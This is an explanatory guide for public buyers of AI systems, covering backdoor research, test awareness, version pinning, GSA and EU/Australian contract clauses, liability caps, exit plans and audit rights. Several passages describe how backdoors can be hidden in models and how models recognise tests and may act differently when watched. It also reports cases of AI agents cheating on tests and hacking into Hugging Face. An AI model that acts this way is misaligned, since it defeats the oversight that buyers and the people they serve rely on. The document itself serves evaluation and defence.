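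*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a tester with black-box access, who sees only inputs and outputs, cannot feasibly find some backdoors, however clever the search. An attacker can take any machine-learning model and add a hidden check based on a digital signature. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the altered model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. To find a difference, the tester would have to forge a signature, which no feasible amount of computing can do if the standard assumptions behind modern cryptography hold.

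Their second result concerns white-box access, where the tester can also read the weights, and covers a narrower class of models that learn from randomly chosen features of their input. A malicious trainer can use the agreed data and training method, tamper only with the random numbers, and produce a backdoor that someone with both the weights and the training data cannot detect. A training record that includes the random numbers would not help if the developer could choose them. They would have to come from an outsider or from a public source the developer couldn't control.

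Both proofs assume a dishonest trainer who controls how the model is built. They don't show that a stranger who plants text on the web can create an equally well-hidden backdoor in a language model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker can't, at least when the rule for triggering the backdoor enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples (the outputs they teach the model to give). To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs the model to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

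Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This result is encouraging for a laboratory investigating a known attack, but it offers a buyer little protection. The defender needs the model's weights and a good sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Those inputs usually come from specialist attack testing or an investigation after an incident. A city using a hosted model has neither the weights nor the inputs. Kaneko treats reconstructing a trigger as a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The 2022 proofs still stand because they concern backdoors planted in other ways, and Kaneko cites later work in which other researchers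 hid backdoors by writing them directly into the weights. Kaneko also cites 2025 research in which backdoors become impossible to defend against when the attacker directly chooses what the model computes, which someone who only poisons data never does.

A clean acceptance test is good evidence against ordinary failures but very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A buyer worried about a deliberate attack has to rely more on who trained the model, how they controlled access to the data, and what the finished system is allowed to access.

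### Models that can tell they are being tested

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. It collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, then asked 12 models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real work, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

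The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest. Google's scores, for example, rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tested models are no longer the leading ones, and if the trend has continued, current models would probably score higher.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not change its behaviour because of it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, and they did not measure whether any model acted on what it noticed. Their records of real work also came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. But they cite other experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes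 an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and how much this matters to a city depends on what the city is testing. There is no obvious reason why a model would give the right benefit deadline in a test and the wrong one in use. The risk is greater for an AI agent that can send messages or change records, because the buyer wants to know whether it will follow its instructions when nobody appears to be checking.

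Tests that resemble real work are harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary requests. The officers can use residents' own wording, avoid neat multiple-choice questions, and send the cases through the same interface as ordinary requests. Before switching to a new version, the city could also send it copies of real requests and mark the answers without releasing them. The city would need a lawful basis for using residents' messages and a way to remove personal details. Connecting the test version to tools that send real letters would be unwise.

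OpenAI researchers proposed a variation in which the tester deletes the model's last reply from a recorded conversation and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the model that produced the original conversation still affected the scores, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, which is easy for a city upgrading from one version to the next.

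### Pinning a version and testing its replacement

These tests are of little use for long if the model changes a week later. With version pinning, the integrator's software requests a specific version of the model instead of a general name that the host may redirect to a newer version. A version's full name often includes a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A city should ask for the full name of the version it tested and require the integrator to use that name.

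Even with the model pinned, the integrator can alter the chatbot's instructions and filters, and the documents the chatbot searches will change whenever benefit rules do. The host may also change how it runs the model, so the nightly questions are still worthwhile. Pinning also carries a safety risk, because the city keeps the old version's faults until it moves to a new one.

Pinned versions also expire. Law Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire the version named above on 30 November, and recommended a replacement. An integrator can't postpone a retirement date set by the model's developer, so the city should ask to see the developer's notice as well as the integrator's timetable.

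An evaluation window is a period when the buyer can use both the current model and its replacement to compare them before switching. The federal GSA clause asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide at least 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones. Law Zava advises running both versions through the same cases and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task.

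If the integrator takes two weeks of a 61-day notice period to tell the city and set up the replacement, 47 days remain. Marking 3,800 answers takes one officer nearly two weeks, which leaves about a month to correct the integrator's instructions and test again. A 15-day window would allow one round of marking and almost no time to fix anything. The city therefore needs its questions, answers and trained markers ready before the notice arrives.

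The buyer should also store the test somewhere it controls. OpenAI had scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November too, according to Law Zava. A customer relying on that service might have had to rebuild its test while checking a new model.

The city also has to decide in advance what to do if the replacement fails the test. It could keep using the old version until the retirement date, then either switch to another model it has already tested or send residents to staff. Without an alternative, it will probably have to accept the replacement whatever the result.

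### What buyers can reuse from government evaluators

A city can't investigate every general risk of a model, but government evaluators have already done some of the work. The main US evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and its name changed because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

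The centre publishes assessments of named models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese developer's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) followed in May, and the centre has since assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. If an integrator proposes one of these models, the city can read the assessment before running its own tests. It should check that the assessment covers the same version, and take into account that the integrator may have fine-tuned the model or added filters.

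These assessments have two limits for an ordinary buyer. They concentrate on foreign models and national security, while the city wants to know about benefit rules. The centre also has an interest in the outcome. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. That interest doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to results whose method others can repeat.

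The testing methods may be more widely useful than the verdicts. NIST has issued guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks, as ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* introduces a list of testing practices from a network of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers how models can cheat in tests of agents. A high score may only mean that an agent found a shortcut, so a buyer should read records of what the agent did.

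Some government tools are free as well. Two of the researchers behind EvalDetectBench work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the team has published its software and data. The software works with any test written for Inspect, an open testing framework, so a technically capable buyer could use it to find out how easily a model recognises the buyer's own test. Most cities would need help from a contractor or a university. Members of the GovAI Coalition could share that cost and any questions about rules that apply across a state. Each city would have to write and hold back the questions about its own services.

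## Writing contract terms and remedies

When a model fails a buyer's test, the contract determines whether the supplier must fix the fault, pay for it or let the buyer leave. Public contracts seldom contain terms for this. The most ambitious attempt to supply them is GSA's clause 552.239-7001. GSA published a first draft in March 2026, rewrote it in June and brought the final version into force on 19 October. Suppliers and campaign groups argued publicly over both drafts, so the clause's history gives a good idea of which terms suppliers resist.

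### What each term does

| Term | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order of precedence | Settles which document applies when two conflict | It binds only the companies that signed |
| Permitted uses | Limits what the buyer may do with the model, and the supplier with the buyer's data | It forbids training on the data but not other uses |
| Notice of changes | Gives the buyer time to test | The supplier never learns that its host changed something |
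| Notice of incidents | Lets the buyer warn people and limit the harm | Nobody recognises the incident |
| Record retention | Preserves evidence for an investigation | The records expire before anyone finds the fault |
| Testing rights | Let the buyer run its own questions on the live system | A bad result has no consequence |
| Flow-down | Passes a duty on to the supplier's own suppliers | A developer refuses to sign |
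| Suspension | Lets the buyer stop using the system at once | The buyer has nothing to use instead |
| Liability | Makes the supplier pay for some of the loss | A cap leaves much of the loss with the buyer |
| Exit | Obliges the supplier to hand over data and help with the move | Nobody has ever tried the export |

An order-of-precedence term protects the buyer from click-through terms, the standard conditions a user accepts by pressing a button. An employee who opens an account may accept a developer's right to change the service at will, even though the city's contract forbids such changes. The final GSA clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts just by browsing a website, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But a city's contract can't override an agreement between two other companies, such as the developer's terms with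 the integrator.

Permitted-use terms need to cover more than training. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) points out that a supplier can truthfully say "we don't train on your data" and still study how a customer uses the product. The supplier could learn, for example, which tasks staff abandon, which requests the model refuses and when one agency's activity suddenly rises, according to Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. The GSA drafts therefore let suppliers use government data only to perform and support the contract, unless the contracting officer (the official responsible for the purchase) authorises another use in writing.

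Strict privacy terms can also interfere with safety work. The March draft limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Four civil-liberties and democracy groups (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026) warned in comments to GSA that the limit could hinder routine safety evaluation and stop suppliers from detecting malfunctions. A city could avoid the problem by letting a few named supplier employees read a random sample of conversations, with personal details removed and each access logged.

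A log retention period that starts at a security incident can end before anyone notices the incident. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days from an incident. If an intruder got in on 1 January and nobody noticed until May, the supplier could already have deleted the evidence. It would be safer to require suppliers to keep all logs for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and for longer once anyone reports an incident. The draft also required suppliers to delete all government data when the contract ended, so a buyer with such a term should export its logs before then.

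### One notice term, written two ways

A vague notice term for the benefits chatbot might read:

> The Supplier will notify the City of significant changes to the AI in a timely manner.

The supplier can defend almost anything it does under this wording. It decides which changes are significant, three months might be timely, and the city gets nothing if the notice never comes. An enforceable version, also invented, takes more space:

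> The Supplier shall email the City's contract manager at least 30 days before changing the model version, the host, the standing instructions or the filters. The email shall name the old and new versions and describe the expected effect on answers. If another company makes the change without warning, the Supplier shall send the email within two working days of learning of the change. If the Supplier misses a deadline, the City may withhold 10 per cent of that month's fee.

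An officer can use a calendar and a copy of the email to check whether the supplier has complied with most of this. The weakest part is "learning of it", because a supplier that doesn't check won't find out. The city could also require the supplier to check the model's version every day and keep the results.

GSA's wording falls between these two. Under the final clause, contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about any "material change that materially increases" biased output, reduces safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The deadline is precise, but the contractor judges what is material and has an interest in calling a change minor. A buyer can define "material" with a measurement instead. For example, the contract might list 200 requests that the chatbot should decline and treat a change as material if the chatbot declines at least five fewer of them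 than before.

Tillipman found the same kind of gap in GSA's rules on data. The June draft let contractors treat technical data as their own unless it revealed "government usage context", a phrase GSA had not defined. Contractors would have applied it inside their own systems, with no duty to record how they classified data. Tillipman proposed asking whether the information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether individually harmless records would reveal this when combined. GSA put a very similar test into the final clause.

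### The GSA clause from March to October

GSA had several aims. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), its notice of the June draft, describes the purpose as basic safeguarding of data. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA also asked commenters whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly alter a model's outputs without any change in the company under contract. It was also carrying out the July 2025 executive order on ideological neutrality. Tillipman's *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) agrees that the March draft addressed real gaps, including weak exit rights and too little authority to test, but objects that GSA packed everything into "one overburdened clause".

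| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control rules remain, but contractors need not pass them down for some open models |
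| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same, or as soon as practicable in an emergency | Notice within seven days |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
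| Neutral and truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must "ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |

### The licence for any lawful purpose

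The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but exempted suppliers from having to retrain the model or alter its weights.

These provisions were hard to reconcile. A supplier that left the weights alone could remove only the filters and instructions around the model. Some refusals come from the model's training and would remain, so the supplier could not be sure whether it had complied. The four groups warned that suppliers would feel forced to deliver answers regardless of risk, and that responsible companies might stop selling to the government.

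Industry also opposed the draft. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the proposal risked "materially compromising" the government's efforts to adopt AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group.

GSA removed both provisions in June. According to Pullin and colleagues, the new licence covered only the purposes set out in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. EPIC (2026) reported that three of the four groups and the civil-rights organisation Upturn welcomed the removal in August. It probably helped that suppliers and their usual critics agreed. The Pentagon has separately demanded "any lawful use" from Anthropic.

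### American AI and open models

The March draft defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and prohibited all others, along with any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, the draft would have excluded an American model that relied on a single piece of Canadian open-source code.

The June draft instead directed contractors to maximise their use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, if they posed no security or control risk.

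The Business Software Alliance (2026) still considered the rule unworkable. Developers routinely fine-tune one model, compress it into a smaller one and release the result under a new name, often with documentation that leaves out the original. The draft gave no test for when a distant foreign ancestor model no longer counts, so a contractor and an auditor could disagree about the same model. The alliance's members would profit from looser rules, but the incomplete bills of materials found on Hugging Face suggest the difficulty is real.

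The final clause treats open models differently depending on how much their publishers disclose. Will (2026) reports in the FedScoop news article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, need not pass the foreign-control requirements down for fully open models or other open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models.

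This distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for problems. But somebody still has to search it, and 250 planted documents are hard to find even in a public dataset. The exception will also help few buyers, since few models are fully open.

### How far the duties travel

The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, including companies it had no contract with. In June, GSA replaced this with separate duties for each of its four supply-chain roles.

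Both platform providers and model publishers objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main complaints among more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, which publishes open models, argued that the publisher of such a model would take on duties over data it might never receive. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

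Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles government data, and only subcontractors have flow-down duties. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors.

This definition of a subcontractor follows the data, which works well for privacy but poorly for controlling how a model behaves. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own machines and the developer never sees the agency's data, the cloud company is a subcontractor but the developer apparently is not. Yet the developer decides how cautious the next version will be. The prime contractor must still warn the agency if safeguards weaken, but it may have to find out from a press release or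 its own tests.

A buyer that wants warnings from the developer therefore needs a separate term. The integrator could promise to use only models whose developers give dated notice of new versions and of changes to safety training. The integrator can't make a developer give notice, but it can choose which models to use, and a developer that refuses would lose the integrator's business for that contract.

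### Notice, testing and suspension

The seven-day rule mainly gives agencies notice of changes that have already happened. In the drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so an agency could use a weakened system for a week, or for much longer if the contractor didn't notice the change. The June draft also required at least 30 days' notice before planned changes, such as replacing a model. Buyers who copy the seven-day rule should also copy the advance notice requirement.

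The March draft would also have let an agency and a contractor agree to revise several paragraphs for each order, including those on changes and on exporting data. A supplier with more bargaining power than the agency could have negotiated away the notice. The June draft required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

The final clause's 72-hour rule covers failures that involve no intruder. For example, a contractor might discover that its engineers have used an agency's prompts to improve a commercial product. This may not be a security incident, but it violates the clause, and the contractor must tell the contracting officer if the violation is material. The weakness is that the contractor has to report itself, knowing that the government can then suspend the system.

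The government's testing rights partly make up for this. The government may run automated tests of the system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Under the March draft, contractors had to provide the tools for testing the live system, configured as government staff use it, and the government could keep its test questions secret. The Business Software Alliance wanted the government to use widely available tests instead. Public tests are fairer to the supplier but easier to train for. The June draft was a reasonable compromise because it let the government keep its tests private unless it cited bias as grounds for action against the contractor, in which case it had to reveal them.

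An agency no longer has to tie a suspension to performance problems, so it can switch off a chatbot that is giving out wrong deadlines before anyone has established the cause. But an official could also use this power to punish a supplier whose model gives politically unwelcome answers. A buyer drafting its own contract might do better to allow immediate suspension for any reason, require written reasons within a few days, and stop payments only if a test confirms the fault. This would give the supplier some protection without delaying the suspension.

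Critics were relieved that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", but they still had some worries. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording left less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

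GSA did not give suppliers everything they asked for. The June draft exempted models built into common commercial products such as word processors, and the Business Software Alliance asked for a wider exemption. The final clause instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. But it excludes AI that contractors use only internally, unless the government receives or uses the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise.

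The final clause is also easier to undo than a statute. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, and the deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to. Palantir has argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule of this kind.

### European and Australian model clauses

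The EU and Australia offer templates that public buyers may adapt, while GSA tells its contracting officers to insert the clause. A template suits more kinds of purchase, but each buyer has to persuade its supplier to accept it.

The EU model clauses, which a network of public buyers updated in 2025 with the European Commission's support, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for others. They follow the structure of the AI Act, with duties on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. They have no equivalent of the "American AI" rule or the lawful-purpose licence. A supplier with reason to think its system no longer meets the clauses must correct it immediately and tell the buyer. This is stricter than GSA's seven-day rule in one respect, because the supplier has to fix the problem as well as report it.

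The EU clauses leave liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract. A buyer that attaches them to a supplier's standard agreement could therefore get detailed safety duties but a liability limit so low that the supplier would pay little for breaching them.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has clauses for agencies buying an AI system and others for sellers that use AI while providing another service, such as a consultancy that drafts a report with a chatbot. GSA mostly leaves out the second situation. The Australian clauses require the seller to get the buying agency's approval and keep records of the use. A wrong figure in a consultant's report can mislead an agency as badly as one from its own chatbot. A city could take its safety duties from the EU clauses, its rule on consultants from the Australian ones, and its deadlines and right to suspend from GSA.

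### What a capped remedy is worth

GSA's final clause limits what a supplier must pay towards decommissioning, the work of shutting the system down, after the government terminates a contract for cause, meaning because the supplier is at fault. The limit is 25 per cent of the affected task or delivery order, which is a single purchase under a larger contract. Suppose the order is worth $2 million and leaving costs the buyer $800,000:

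25% × $2,000,000 = $500,000, the most the supplier pays.

$800,000 − $500,000 = $300,000, which the buyer bears.

The supplier pays the actual cost or the cap, whichever is lower, so small changes in the facts can shift a lot of the loss to the buyer:

| Situation (invented figures) | Supplier pays at most | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million order, leaving costs $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
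| The same order, but leaving costs $400,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| The fault affects only a $500,000 order, but leaving still costs $800,000 | $125,000 | $675,000 |
| $2 million order, but only $350,000 of the $800,000 counts as decommissioning | $350,000 | $450,000 |

The last row matters because the March draft did not define "reasonable decommissioning costs". Closing accounts and deleting data would surely count, but retraining staff or paying more for a replacement might not. A buyer should list the costs it expects to recover. It should also set the cap as a share of the whole contract if several orders depend on the same model.

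In both drafts, the supplier would have owed decommissioning costs only if the government terminated the contract over the unbiased AI principles. A supplier that concealed a weakened safeguard would not have owed them under that provision. A buyer that cares about safety should attach the remedy to safety duties such as notice, retention and testing.

Even then, a capped payment may be a weak deterrent. If a supplier thinks there is a one in ten chance that the buyer will discover a breach and terminate, the expected cost of a payment capped at $500,000 is at most $50,000. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would look expensive by comparison, though the supplier would also risk its reputation and the rest of the contract. The payment goes to the buyer, so a resident who lost benefits because of a wrong answer gets nothing from it.

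Smaller and more certain remedies may work better for an ordinary city. If a $2 million order runs for a year, the monthly fee is about $167,000, and withholding 10 per cent of it for a missed notice costs the supplier about $16,700. The city already holds the money, so it doesn't have to sue, and a supplier that disagrees has to object. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so the city should record how it estimated its loss.

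Suppliers usually want a cap on all their liability, and a buyer with little bargaining power will probably have to accept one. The buyer can still ask to exclude deliberate concealment and breaches of confidentiality from the cap. A supplier may refuse unlimited liability for a model's mistakes because it can't fully control them, but it has less excuse for refusing unlimited liability if it hides those mistakes.

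### Leaving, and a second supplier

Suspension and termination are useful only if the buyer can manage without the system. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers had little time to prepare for the 19 days without them.

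A liability clause would probably have done little for these customers. Contracts commonly excuse failures caused by events outside a company's control, and a government order is a standard example. The developer also couldn't have given thirty days' notice, because it didn't choose the date. A buyer in this position needs the right to stop paying, the right to leave without a penalty if the interruption lasts beyond a set number of days, and another system to use in the meantime.

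An exit plan for the benefits chatbot would cover these steps:

1. The city keeps its own copies of the benefit documents, standing instructions, test questions and conversation logs.
2. The supplier exports everything else the city needs in a common format. The March GSA draft required machine-readable exports complete enough for another system to rebuild the data and the links within it.
3. The city tries the export once a year by loading it into a different product.
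4. The contract obliges the supplier to keep the service running at the existing price for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while the city moves.
5. The supplier deletes the city's data only after the city confirms that the move has worked, then certifies the deletion.
6. If everything else fails, the chatbot's page shows a telephone number, and the city has enough staff to answer the calls.

Ownership affects the first two steps. Both GSA drafts gave the government ownership of custom work, and the March draft expressly included models that a contractor had fine-tuned for the government. The Business Software Alliance objected that this could also cover ordinary improvements that suppliers make to products for all their customers. A city could instead own only its examples and instructions, and hold a licence to use the fine-tuned model until the move is complete. If that model runs only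 on the developer's own service, the city can't move it and would need the examples to train a replacement.

A second supplier must not depend on the same model, developer or cloud host as the first, so the city should ask which of these each product relies on. If two integrators' chatbots had both used one of the withdrawn models, both chatbots would have failed on the same day. The withdrawal affected only two models, so an older Anthropic model might have served as a temporary replacement. That would not help if the developer went out of business or lost a dispute with the government. An open-weight model that the city or its integrator has already downloaded is harder to withdraw, though someone must maintain and test it.

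Whether a standby is worth its price depends on the service. Suppose keeping a second chatbot ready and tested costs $60,000 a year. If an outage costs the city $5,000 a day in extra call-centre staff, a 19-day outage costs $95,000, and the standby pays for itself only if one happens in about two years out of three. For a service that loses $50,000 a day, the same outage costs $950,000, and one every 15 years would justify the expense. Most cities could reasonably rely on the telephone when a benefits chatbot fails and pay for a standby only for services where people can't safely wait.

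A tested standby also makes the city's threat to suspend the first supplier more credible.

### Whether anyone has enforced such a term

There appears to be no public record of a government body suspending a system, withholding payment or terminating a contract because a vendor breached an AI safety term. New York's mayor presented the closure of MyCity as a way to save money, Michigan's unemployment contracts had no meaningful terms of this kind to enforce, and the city reviewer turned down a secretive vendor before there was a contract.

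The GSA clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, and GSA scheduled it to be added to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. An agency is unlikely to have completed a termination under it yet. The lack of public cases under older contracts is harder to interpret, because buyers and suppliers often settle disputes privately, and a supplier may fix a fault after one firm email that mentions the contract. The lack of cases doesn't prove that the terms have no effect, but it does mean that nobody can yet point to a term that made a supplier's AI safer.

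A buyer negotiating now can gather some evidence by asking the supplier's existing customers whether they have received a notice of weakened safeguards, suspended the system or withheld a fee, and what happened next.

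## Using audit rights

Many contract terms depend on the supplier to report its own failures. An audit right lets the buyer check whether those reports are true. Okoro and Radeljić point out that without one, the buyer may never get complete information, because the supplier can withhold it by citing intellectual property, security or the buyer's limited contractual rights.

### What an audit clause must settle

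A clause that reads "the City may audit the Supplier on reasonable notice" gives the city very little, since the supplier can dispute every detail once the auditor asks to begin. For the benefits chatbot, a usable clause would settle at least these points (the terms are invented):

| Point | A workable term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Data use, model versions and incident reports, for every system that handles the city's data | The supplier shows only its best-run product |
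| Depth of access | The live system, named records and staff interviews | The auditor gets a slide presentation |
| Choice of auditor | The city picks from five firms with no financial tie to the supplier | The supplier offers the firm that designed its controls |
| Payment | The city pays for routine audits, the supplier for a repeat after a serious finding | Nobody budgets for an audit |
| Notice | Twenty working days for a routine visit, two if the city suspects a breach | The supplier has months to tidy up |
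| Confidentiality | The auditor protects trade secrets but may report any finding to the city | The supplier uses secrecy to block a bad report |
| Frequency | Once a year, and after a serious incident or a new model | The only audit describes a system that no longer exists |
| Findings | The city gets the full report, and the supplier has ten days to correct factual errors | The supplier edits the conclusions |
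| Consequences | A deadline for repairs, a second check and a withheld fee if it fails | The city files the report and forgets it |

Because of public-records laws, the auditor should keep trade secrets in its own files and leave them out of the report.

The scope of an audit can determine whether it is worth having. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their findings. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research and policy news, the researchers reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI reported in its own account that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that the training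 had then reinforced it. A buyer would want to know whether the next model is likely to behave the same way, but would have to rely on OpenAI's account to judge that.

A city's right to inspect its integrator doesn't extend to the developer, so the city should ask the integrator to obtain whatever audit reports the developer has. The audit clause should also specify what happens if a company refuses access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do. In its contract, the city could treat a record that the supplier won't show as a failed check.

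### Four ways to check one claim

Suppose the integrator promises, "We never use customer data for training." The auditor first has to establish what this covers. "Customer data" may not include uploaded files or the ratings that residents give to answers. "Training" may exclude the filters around the model, and "we" may exclude the cloud host and the developer.

With black-box access, an auditor can plant a fact and see whether it turns up later. The auditor tells the chatbot that an invented form has the reference number 482913, waits for the next model version, and then uses a new account to ask for the number. Search and memory have to be switched off, or the chatbot might fetch the number from a stored conversation. A random guess has a one in a million chance of being right, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that somebody had trained on the conversation. A wrong answer would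 be only weak evidence against this, because models don't memorise most text that appears only once in their training data, and the supplier might have used the conversation to train a different model.

An auditor who can see the probabilities the model assigns to text can run a more sensitive test. The city invents 1,000 reference numbers, sends a random 500 through the chatbot and keeps the other 500 secret. If a later model gives consistently higher probabilities to the numbers sent through the chatbot than to the secret ones, somebody probably trained it on them, even if it never produces one in an answer. White-box access would also let the auditor study the weights, but these contain no list of the training data, so a negative result would again leave some doubt.

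The auditor can trace where the conversations went by reading the access logs for the stored conversations, the deletion records, and the training records for each model. The auditor should also compile its own list of training runs from the supplier's computing bills, because a run the supplier left off its list would still have incurred computing costs.

Staff interviews are the best way to learn about exceptions that nobody wrote down. An engineer might recall, for example, that a colleague copied a week of failed conversations into a test set that another team later used for fine-tuning. People can misremember, or repeat what a manager told them to say, so the auditor should interview them separately and then check the logs for the copied file.

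For this claim, an auditor will probably learn more from documents and interviews than from any access to the model. Access is more useful for a claim such as "the chatbot never tells an eligible resident not to apply", which the auditor can check by asking the chatbot questions. A buyer should therefore decide which claims matter before negotiating over access.

### The argument about black-box access

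In 2024, outside evaluators of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little and distinguished four kinds of access. Black-box access gives no view of the model's internals, white-box access gives a full view, and grey-box access gives a partial one, such as the probabilities in the example above. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, data and internal test results.

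Their main argument is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they tend to find the failures they already thought to look for. White-box access lets testers calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide.

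Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box tester can also check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish liberal users from conservative ones. If they don't, the model can hardly adapt its answers to users' politics, and that finding would be better evidence than any number of conversations without flattery.

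The example is persuasive in principle, but Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the tools for reading a model's internals were unreliable in 2024. White-box access doesn't guarantee detection either, because one of the 2022 proofs about undetectable backdoors applies even to testers who can read the weights.

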